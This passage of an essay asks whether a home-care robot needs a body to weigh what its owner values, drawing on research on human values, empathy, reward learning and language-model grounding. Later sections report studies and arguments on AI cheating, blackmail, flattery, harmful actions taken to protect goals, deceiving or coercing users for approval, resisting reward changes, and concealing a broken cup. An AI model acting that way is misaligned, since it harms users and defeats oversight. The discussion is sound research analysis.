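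Real people differ less than this, but most of the variation in their values is between individuals in the same country. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three large surveys, covering 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, cite this study for the estimate that a person's country explains on average only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation between individuals. The rest is between people in the same country, though some of it will be noise, since people misread questions and answer them in different moods.

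Knowing someone's country tells us little about their values because people differ so much within each country. *Burnout among psychotherapists* (2022), which found a similar pattern in 12 European countries, interprets the small differences between countries this way, rather than as a sign that people everywhere want the same things. On this evidence, having the same kind of body isn't enough to make people give things the same weight, even if they also live in the same country.

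Even a single person's priorities may change. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) followed 10,860 people over 11 years. Differences between people accounted for 45 to 59 per cent of the variation, depending on the type of value, and the rest was variation in each person's answers between surveys. The importance of pleasure varied most within individuals.

Two people can also rank things in the same order and still want the robot to choose differently. The owner gives the cup a weight of 10 and the tablet 3. Suppose her sister also puts the cup first, but gives it a weight of 4 and the tablet 3. The robot has a 0.9 chance of catching the tablet but only a 0.5 chance of catching the cup, which is further away. By the owner's weights, reaching for the cup saves 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average and reaching for the tablet saves 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the robot should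 try for the cup. By her sister's weights, reaching for the cup saves only 0.5 × 4 = 2 and reaching for the tablet still saves 2.7, so the robot should try for the tablet. A ranking of values is therefore not enough to decide which one the robot should reach for, however many people share it.

People can agree on a value in the abstract but apply it differently. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and Britain, most of them students, for situations in which particular values mattered. Typical answers differed between the countries and varied a lot within each one. In a second study, 677 participants could usually match examples to the right value, even examples that only people in another country had given. The paper also cites research in which people in Turkey valued equality as highly as other Europeans but supported equality between men and women less strongly. A robot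 that knew only that its owner valued equality would not know how strongly she supported equality between men and women.

### Do people need their own pain to feel for someone else's?

The surveys measure what people care about in general. Experiments on pain come closer to testing the idea that we care about other people's bodies because we have similar ones. If people use their own capacity for pain to respond to someone else's pain, dulling that capacity should also dull the response.

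Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, tested this on 102 people. They gave 49 an inert pill and convinced them it was a strong painkiller, while the other 53 took no pill. Each participant then received electric shocks in a brain scanner and watched another person apparently receive them. The researchers told participants that the other person's pain was unchanged.

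Compared with the control group, people who had taken the pill rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower, a fairly large effect. They also rated the other person's pain 0.52 standard deviations lower and the unpleasantness of watching it 0.44 lower. The scans showed less activity in parts of the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex, two brain areas that respond both to one's own pain and to the sight of someone else's. Those areas also respond to many other things, so their activity alone would not show that the two experiences use the same process, which is why the researchers changed people's pain instead of only measuring it.

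In a second experiment, 50 people took the fake painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the brain's receptors for natural opioids. Naltrexone cancelled the placebo's effects. People who took naltrexone rated their own pain 0.62 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, and the other person's pain 0.70 standard deviations higher.

Follow-up studies have complicated this result. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, put a fake painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 people who responded to the placebo, and showed them pictures of other people hurting their right or left hands. The participants did not respond less to injured right hands, as they should have if people match an injury to the same part of their own body. However, an unplanned analysis suggested that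 the gel reduced empathy in general.

In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tested the drug without the placebo. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, without saying what either was. Naltrexone blocks the body's natural pain relief, so they expected it to increase both pain and empathy. But people on naltrexone rated their own pain lower and found the other person's pain less unpleasant to watch, while their estimates of how much the other person was suffering did not change significantly. Both ratings fell when they were expected to rise, which makes it harder to say what the drug was doing. Braunstein and colleagues also note that all the placebo studies came from their own laboratory and still needed independent replication, though another group had found similar effects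 with the painkiller acetaminophen.

The experiments suggest that being able to feel pain helps people respond to pain in others. They do not show that it is necessary, because people with dulled pain still recognised that the shocks hurt. The researchers measured ratings and brain activity, and did not test whether anyone helped.

People in more pain do not necessarily care more about others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) reports that people with complete spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy people on a questionnaire about concern for others, and that chronic pain made people less inclined to respond helpfully. This matters to designers who hope that a vulnerable robot will be kind, because a robot in constant difficulty might attend mainly to itself.

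### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They break bones and burn themselves without noticing, so they have to learn from others which injuries hurt. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied how these people judge the pain of others.

The patients' ratings of painful situations described in words did not differ from those of the control group, and the patients were about as likely to infer pain from a facial expression. When they watched video clips of painful events in which they could neither see nor hear a reaction, they rated the pain lower on average and felt less distress than the control group, but their answers varied more. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy tended to give higher ratings, while the control group showed no such link.

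So people can recognise pain in others and care about it without having felt it themselves, but having felt it helps when there are few other clues. Someone who has hit their own thumb with a hammer can tell that it hurts another person without seeing that person's face. The patients seem to have relied on what people had told them and on a general willingness to take suffering seriously.

Later brain scans partly support this interpretation. *Walking a fine line* (2013) summarises them as showing that the sight of pain activated the insula and midcingulate cortex in these patients, as it did in other people. But *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) points out that the patients also used other areas at the front of the brain, and may have reached a similar response by thinking about the other person's situation. If so, a machine that never felt pain might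 be able to do something similar.

The patients are still a poor model for a machine with no body. They feel fear, hunger and grief, and most of them presumably had parents who comforted them. They could draw on this to understand that pain is bad, even though they have never felt it. The study shows that someone can lack one important part of bodily life and still care about it in others, but it can't show how many parts someone could lack and still care.

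### When the person in pain supports the wrong team

Rival football fans have the same kind of body and even the same hobby. Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010), in *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, had fans watch a supporter of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks. The fans could then reduce the other person's pain by accepting some pain themselves.

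The best predictors of whether someone would help a fellow fan were activity in their anterior insula while watching him suffer and how much concern they said they felt. For rival fans, the best predictors of refusing to help were activity in the nucleus accumbens, an area that often responds to rewards, and a low opinion of the rival. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* (2013) adds that the insula responded more strongly to a fellow fan's pain than to a rival's. Some participants may have enjoyed watching the rival suffer, but brain activity alone can't establish this, because the same area can respond to different things.

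Group membership has affected responses to other people's pain in other settings. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* (2018) describes an experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian participants watched needles prick Chinese and Caucasian faces. The participants' anterior cingulate cortex responded more to a painful prick than to a harmless touch when the face belonged to their own group, but not when it belonged to the other.

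These results are strong evidence that a shared body isn't enough. A rival fan's hand hurts in the same way as a friend's, and the fan watching knows this. The results also complicate Millidge's suggestion that empathy spreads from oneself to similar creatures, because team loyalty seems to matter even when the bodies are alike. If anything, they fit Byrnes's idea of a friend-or-enemy setting better. They do not show that people feel nothing for outsiders, and the experiment would have been pointless if nobody had been willing to help a rival.

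### Can someone know what is wrong and not care?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulation and a lack of empathy or remorse. Psychopathic offenders have human bodies, and most of them grew up among people, so studying them can test the motivational version of the objection without relying on imagined robots.

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser compared psychopathic offenders with other offenders and with healthy people in a 2010 paper called "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care". They asked participants to judge moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. All three groups showed the same pattern of judgements, and thought it less acceptable to cause the harm through direct physical contact, such as by pushing someone, than from a distance. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand the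 difference between right and wrong but that this understanding doesn't govern what they do.

If that is correct, neither a human body nor ordinary moral knowledge is enough to make someone care. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about caring. It measured judgements about imaginary cases, and the evidence that the participants didn't care came from their diagnosis and from how psychopathic people tend to behave.

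Later research supports part of the conclusion. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) finds that psychopathic traits affect whether people would do something, but not whether they judge it acceptable. It also lists several earlier studies in which people with such traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save many, so Cima and her colleagues' result does not hold in every study. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) that found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement.

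There are also signs that psychopathic people's moral knowledge is not completely normal. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an online study in which some Americans judged what they personally found acceptable and others judged what society would. Its results suggest that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can learn from words alone. Its participants also answered separate questions about frightening someone, and psychopathic traits did affect those judgements.

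We would expect roughly this from Boyd's account of sympathy, because someone who feels less for other people should miss some of what upsets them, even if he knows the rules perfectly well. A psychopathic lodger in the owner's house could probably say that breaking her late husband's cup would be wrong, but might be surprised by how long she cried.

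## Can a machine learn from people how much things matter?

Other people taught the psychopathic lodger that breaking the cup would be wrong, and they could teach a machine too. If its own body doesn't teach it how much things matter to people, it might learn this by watching what people do, reading what they write or asking them. It would then have to act on what it had learned, which the lodger fails to do.

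### Watching the owner choose

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain rewards that an artificial agent could use. Engineers have since inferred rewards from expert driving and used them to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings.

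Suppose the home-care robot watches its owner choose between keepsakes and gadgets for a year. A common method assumes that she chooses noisily, so that she usually picks what she values more but sometimes slips. The odds that she saves the cup and not the tablet are then

P(cup) / P(tablet) = e^((V(cup) − V(tablet)) / T)

V is the value of each object to her, and T measures how erratic her choices are. If she favours the keepsake in nine out of ten such choices, the odds are 9 to 1, so the difference in value is ln 9, or about 2.2, times T. Her choices alone don't determine T, because a difference of 2.2 with T = 1 predicts the same behaviour as a difference of 22 with T = 10. A robot that used only her values could ignore this, because multiplying them all by ten doesn't change which object to catch. But a robot that had to compare her loss with its own need for charge, or with her sister's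 wishes, would have to know which difference was right.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, adds that choices reveal what people value only if the observer makes the right assumptions about what options those people have and what they know. If the model leaves out something that affects a choice, the inferred reward will wrongly include its effect. The owner may keep her husband's letters in the attic and never go up to read them because she has bad knees. A robot whose model left out her knees would conclude that the letters didn't matter to her.

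People also change their minds as they find out what they want. A widow might give away her husband's coat in March and wish in June that she hadn't. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even methods that account for people's uncertainty or errors have generally assumed that a person's way of choosing stays the same.

### One movement, three explanations

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann found a more basic difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner.

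Suppose both objects fall while the robot is across the room, and the owner reaches for the cup. Three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Value of cup | Value of tablet | How she chooses | What the robot should save for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 10 | 3 | Takes what she values most | Cup |
| She is anti-rational | −10 | −3 | Takes what she values least | Tablet |
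| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Reaches for cups regardless | Either |

More observation wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, and all three explanations still fit her behavior. Without other information, the machine cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one, whatever it does.

The obvious reply is that the anti-rational explanation is absurdly contrived, and that a sensible machine would prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this preference fails:

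1. Any explanation that fits has to generate the person's behaviour, so the simplest one can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the behaviour into a bad explanation. One version gives a reward of 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for anything else. Another says that she wants nothing and simply behaves that way.
3. These bad explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.
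4. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is almost as simple, because it needs only a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner.

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the bad ones, because it has to include how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to explain that difference.

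The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation was a single character, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

The machine needs an assumption about the planner to choose between these explanations. If it assumes that people are more likely to choose what they value, it can reject the anti-rational explanation, and if her choices vary with what is at stake, it can also reject the idea that she wants nothing. The noisy model above makes this assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann think the model is too strong, since people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. They suggest looking for weaker "normative assumptions". One candidate might be that people cry over things they are sorry to lose. The machine couldn't learn this just by watching her cry, because her crying would also fit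 the anti-rational explanation if she cried when she was pleased.

People often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation. A body like ours might help a machine here, because if it made choices as people do, it could use its own case as a guide to theirs, much as Yoshida and Man's agents used their own expressions to interpret a partner's hunger. But the machine would still be assuming that people resembled it, and guessing correctly what its owner wants would not make it want the same thing.

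Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with the person's reward as the "ought". The comparison is rather loose, because her attachment to the cup is a fact about her. The machine lacks a premise connecting her behaviour with her attachment, and scientists need premises of this kind whenever they infer something they can't observe. The result supports the informational version of the objection against a machine that only watches, but designers could answer much of the objection by building in assumptions that people already make about one another. They would have to choose these assumptions carefully. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the assumed model of how a person makes decisions is wrong, the inferred reward may not be the person's own.

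### What words contain

People often write about what other people want, so a machine that learned from their writing might pick up their assumptions about this along with their values. Heylighen thinks language models do this. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the human meaning of words these models recover. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 features, under the same instructions as the large groups of people who had already rated them. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

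Seven of the features were not tied to any particular sense or movement. They included valence, which is how good or bad something is, and arousal, which is how exciting or calming it is. Six features concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body. The other five measured how much people experience something through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, torso or head.

For each model and feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another:

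| Kind of feature | Comparisons made | No evidence that the model fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

On valence, all four models agreed with individual people more closely than people agreed with one another. This may be because a model's rating is close to the average opinion, while each person's rating includes some quirks. GPT-3.5's valence ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the human average. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.38 for actions of the foot and leg.

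These models had no bodies, and they were worst at the features a robot's body might help with most, such as what people do with a thing and how it feels in the hand. They were best at a group of features that includes whether the thing is good or bad. This is strong evidence against the idea that a machine needs a body to learn roughly what people like and dislike. However, the human ratings were public and may have been in the models' training data. Xu and colleagues found similar results with other sets of ratings, but those were public too.

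However, a robot can't learn from a rating of "cup" what a particular cup means to a widow. Models may also fail to use what they know. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two kinds of task. In one, the models rated nouns on 14 features, such as emotion and morality. The best model's average correlation with people's ratings was about 0.76, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.87, and larger models did better.

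In the other task, the models listed associations for abstract words such as "justice". The best correlation was about 0.38, against a human ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. The models mentioned feelings and other inner states less often than people did and relied more on associations between words. On the 93 words in both tasks, the models reached 78 per cent of the human ceiling when they rated the words and 32 per cent when they listed associations.

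If the home-care robot uses what it has learned about the sentimental value of keepsakes only when someone asks, it may treat a treasured cup as ordinary crockery, because nobody will ask it to rate the cup as it falls. But listing associations is a different task from deciding what to do, and designers could have the robot rate everything in the house in advance.

### Does it help to see?

Models that learn from images may represent things more as people do, though mainly how things look and feel. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely connected with sight, and the strength of this connection accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. The figure was only 26 per cent for Gemini compared with PaLM. The models in each pair also differed in ways other than their training on images.

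Later studies compared more closely matched models, with mixed results. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, found that versions of Llama also trained on images judged the concreteness of words more like people do than the text-only versions did. But on a test of sensory knowledge in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), the text-only model BERT scored 72 per cent and VisualBERT, which is built on it, scored 64. Chlapanis and colleagues also examined multimodal models and found that they did not close the gap in free association.

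There is less evidence about whether such models judge what they see the way people do. In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026), three models rated how positive or negative animated films were. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.43 on average, much weaker than the agreement on single words. The correlation was only 0.27 for judgements about what characters were thinking.

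These studies weaken the informational version of the objection, because models without bodies already contain a good deal of information about what people value. For the same reason, they weaken one reason for giving a machine a body. They don't test a robot that learns by handling cups, let alone one that learns in human company, as Pezzulo and colleagues propose, because a model that is shown films does not act on anything.

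### Emotion concepts that affect behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2026 that knowledge of feelings affects what the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. They had the model write 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they took the average activity for its stories and subtracted the average for all the stories. The resulting patterns were arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions, with one main axis running from bad to good and another from calm to excited. Strengthening or weakening some of these patterns changed how often the model cheated on tasks, attempted blackmail or flattered users.

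Much of this structure seems to come from learning to predict text. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had not been trained to act as an assistant. The good–bad axis correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. But Claude had written the stories for both studies, so Hollowell's result concerns how Gemma represents emotion as Claude depicts it. Hollowell also did not test whether the patterns affected Gemma's behavior.

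*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives some causal evidence from three small open models. Each model read pairs of matched messages, such as one about getting into a PhD programme and one about being turned down. In 69 to 85 per cent of pairs, the good news made a warm reply more likely and the bad news made it less likely. Adding a model's internal pattern for good news while it read a neutral message also made its reply warmer.

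These findings count against a strong reading of the motivational version of the objection, which says that a machine's knowledge of feelings has no effect on what it does until someone adds a motive. They don't show that this knowledge makes a machine act for people's good, since changing emotion patterns could also make Claude behave worse. Zare thinks the evidence shows that the patterns have effects, but not yet that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act as emotions do in people.

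It also matters whose feelings affect the machine. *The Pain Axis* (2026) measured an internal pattern associated with pain in 25 language models. The pattern's average level, on a standardised scale, was 0.84 for first-person sentences about pain and −0.07 for third-person ones, and it was lower for the third person in every model. The user's physical pain ranked last among 21 categories of scenario. The models might represent other people's pain through a different pattern, so these results don't prove indifference. But a robot that responded strongly to "I am in pain" and weakly to "she is in pain" would have the bias that advocates of coupling want to remove.

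Even a model that knows many people's values has to act on some of them and not others. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a measure of a model's preferences as an assistant partly predicts its preferences when it plays other characters, but that no single set of preferences underlies them all. The same model could play a devoted carer or a pawnbroker, and would presumably choose a different object in each role.

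Developers try to teach models how much things matter to people through reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. This method is imperfect too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with others. Two robots trained on the same human judgements could therefore end up with somewhat different priorities.

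### Asking the owner

A robot could find out about the cup much faster by asking. The philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks that language is more than a convenience. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, which means getting a machine to serve human values even when the values and circumstances are complicated. The main argument compares a machine with an employee:

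1. Aligning a machine with people is a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent.
2. Such problems arise because one party lacks information that the other has, and not from conflicting values as such.
3. The more complicated the missing information is, the more flexible the means of communication has to be.
4. Language is uniquely flexible, because speakers can combine words to express their goals as precisely as they like.
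5. So complicated cases of alignment require language.

LaCroix supports the second step with two cases. Two people with the same goal can still fail if they can't share information. For example, if one of them thinks of a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, the guesser will probably get it wrong. Conversely, if a principal knows everything an agent knows, economic theory implies that the principal can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent do what the principal wants.

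The result about contracts does little to protect the teacup. Suppose the owner knows that her robot cares only about resale value. By the robot's weights, reaching for the cup is worse than reaching for the tablet by 268.2, so she would have to pay it more than that each time to reach for the cup. Complete information lets her work out the payment, but it doesn't change the robot's values. The contract also works only if she can pay and the robot can't just take the money. The motivational version of the objection therefore remains even with better communication.

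LaCroix also argues that the objectives of current machines are as rigid as the hand-written rules of early AI. Inverse reinforcement learning lets a machine learn its objective from people's behaviour, but LaCroix objects that many rewards explain the same behaviour, that behaviour is only a proxy for values, and that there may be no time to observe enough of it when the stakes are high. Values also change, so training a machine in advance will not be enough.

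Language can tell the home-care robot about cases it might never see in years of watching. Its owner can say, "Save the cup, unless I've fallen and need the tablet to call for help." But Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to speech, because speaking is behaviour too. An anti-rational owner who wanted the cup broken would also say "save the cup". Language helps because people assume that speakers usually mean what they say, and the robot needs to assume this too.

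Dogs might seem a counterexample, since many care about their owners even though they can't talk. LaCroix can answer that simple signals are enough for simple values. A dog can learn not to touch the cup, but nobody can tell it about the call for help. LaCroix also accepts that language is not sufficient for alignment, since people who speak fluently with each other still want different things.

LaCroix argued in 2024 that language models offer little hope because they learn the form of language without its meaning. This is disputed, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's work shows, and LaCroix adds that a merely functional understanding might be enough for some kinds of alignment. A robot that could follow the owner's instruction about the tablet would understand enough for that job, whatever philosophers decided about meaning, but it would still need to be disposed to do as she asked.

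### Robots that can plan a dangerous task

Engineers already use language models to plan what robots do, and several benchmarks test whether these planners avoid harm. In SafeAgentBench, which Sheng Yin and colleagues released in December 2024, agents in a simulated home received 750 instructions, some harmless and others that would cause fires, breakages or injuries. In the first version of the study, the best agent completed 69 per cent of the safe tasks but refused only 5 per cent of the hazardous ones. In a later version, the most cautious agent refused 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions, and changing the language model made little difference.

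The agents needed a fair understanding of the home to carry out the tasks, so a lack of competence does not explain why they rarely refused. The results don't show whether they knew about the dangers and gave them too little weight, or never checked for danger at all. When the researchers added a step in which a model checked each action for safety, agents refused many more hazardous tasks, but also some harmless ones. The agents ran on models that are now two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current robots.

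The ASIMOV benchmark, which Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses the question more directly. Models must judge which actions would be undesirable in situations created from robot camera scenes and hospital injury reports. Models given the best automatically generated "constitution", a list of written rules for robots, agreed with human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time. A second version later that year added videos of situations turning dangerous, and tested whether models would step in and whether they respected the physical limits of a particular robot.

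Together, the two results hint that robots may take actions they can identify as dangerous, but the evidence is limited because the tasks and models were different. IS-Bench, another benchmark from 2025, tests whether an agent takes precautions at the right moment during a household task. Leading models often didn't, and although prompting them to reason about safety helped, they then often failed to finish the task.

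None of these benchmarks includes a case quite like the teacup. A robot can pass them by learning widely shared prohibitions, such as not starting a fire. To choose between two harmless objects, it has to learn how much each one matters to a particular person.

Research on language models without robots comes closer to measuring weights. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) asked models which of two goals was more important and which of two harms was worse, for many different pairs. The researchers then placed the goals on one scale and the harms on another, using the formula

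P(goal A ranks above goal B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Here u is a goal's position on the scale. If goal A is 2 units above goal B, the model should rank A higher about 88 per cent of the time. The scales reproduced the direction of 99 per cent of the comparisons between goals and 98 per cent of those between harms, so the models' rankings were very consistent. The researchers hypothesised that a model is more willing to do harm to protect a more important goal, and they combined the scales to predict when it would. If they are right, a model can rank a harm as severe and still cause it to protect a goal it ranks highly enough. A robot's designers would therefore need to check both whether it recognises its owner's losses and how it compares them with its task.

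### Costs kept apart from the world model

Yann LeCun proposed a design in which this comparison has a place of its own. His 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" describes an agent with separate modules for perceiving the world, predicting it, choosing actions and calculating costs. The world model predicts what each plan would lead to, the cost module scores the result, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest score. In symbols, the cost of a state s is

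C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms are "intrinsic costs", which designers build in and training cannot change. They play the role of pain, hunger and other basic drives. LeCun wanted them fixed so that the agent couldn't gradually train itself into bad behaviour. The TC terms belong to a trainable "critic", which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Another module adjusts the weights u and v to suit the task. In later talks LeCun called the approach "objective-driven AI" and added guardrails, which are further costs that every plan must satisfy.

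LeCun, an advocate of world models, has proposed a design that reflects the objection's first premise, since someone has to write the agent's intrinsic costs however good its world model becomes. He suggests some that resemble an animal's needs, such as maintaining its energy supply, and one that would make the agent feel good when people nearby seem happy, to encourage empathy.

That last cost could give the teacup weight in the robot's decisions even if no one had mentioned teacups. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each day it sees its owner looking sad, and has learned that she would be sad for ten days about the cup and three about the tablet. The losses are then 10 and 3, as in the original example, and the robot reaches for the cup. It learned how sad she would be by watching her, but it acts on that knowledge because of the built-in cost.

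But the cost measures only visible sadness, so it can miss her loss. If the cup broke while she was out, the robot could buy an identical one, hide the pieces and say nothing. If she never noticed, its cost would be zero, even though her own cup was gone. In a 2023 response to LeCun's paper, Steven Byrnes argued that nobody yet knows how to write intrinsic costs that would make such an agent care about people, and that the design leaves the main problem of alignment unsolved.

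### Rewards from measurements

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI will soon learn mostly from its own experience instead of human data. They prefer rewards based on the measured consequences of an action, which they call "grounded", to rewards based on human prejudgement. Someone who rates a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudging the cake, but if they eat the cake and report how it tasted, the reward is grounded. Other grounded signals might include heart rate, exam results, profit, energy use and carbon dioxide levels.

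Grounding a reward in this way is different from grounding a concept, since a robot could receive a reward from a heart monitor without understanding hearts. There are also far too many measurements for a robot to follow them all. The tablet's resale price and the owner's pulse when she hears something break are both measured signals, but no measurement determines which of them should count.

Silver and Sutton recognise this and propose that people should choose the goal. A user would state one, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would combine relevant signals, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps walked, into a reward. The user's feedback would then adjust the combination. They think this would need only a little human data and would make mistakes correctable. For example, if a machine started turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before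 it did too much damage.

Byrnes replied within weeks in "'The Era of Experience' has an unsolved technical alignment problem". He argued that if the user's approval ultimately determines the reward, a capable agent has a reason to obtain approval by whatever means work best, including deceiving or coercing the user. An agent that understood its situation might also try to prevent people from changing its reward, because a different reward would lead it to abandon its current goals. Byrnes thinks people avoid treating one another this way largely because of innate social drives. He wants researchers to work out which reward function would produce similar drives in a machine before they build very capable agents of this kind.

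The disagreement is partly about timing. Silver and Sutton's method could work well while people can see what the machine is doing and the machine can't do much to influence their feedback. The owner would probably notice that her robot was buying the wrong groceries, and the robot would have little to gain from hiding this. Byrnes worries about a machine that can predict what the owner will notice. Feedback is also a poor way to learn about losses that happen only once. The owner could tell her robot that it should have saved the cup only after the cup had broken.
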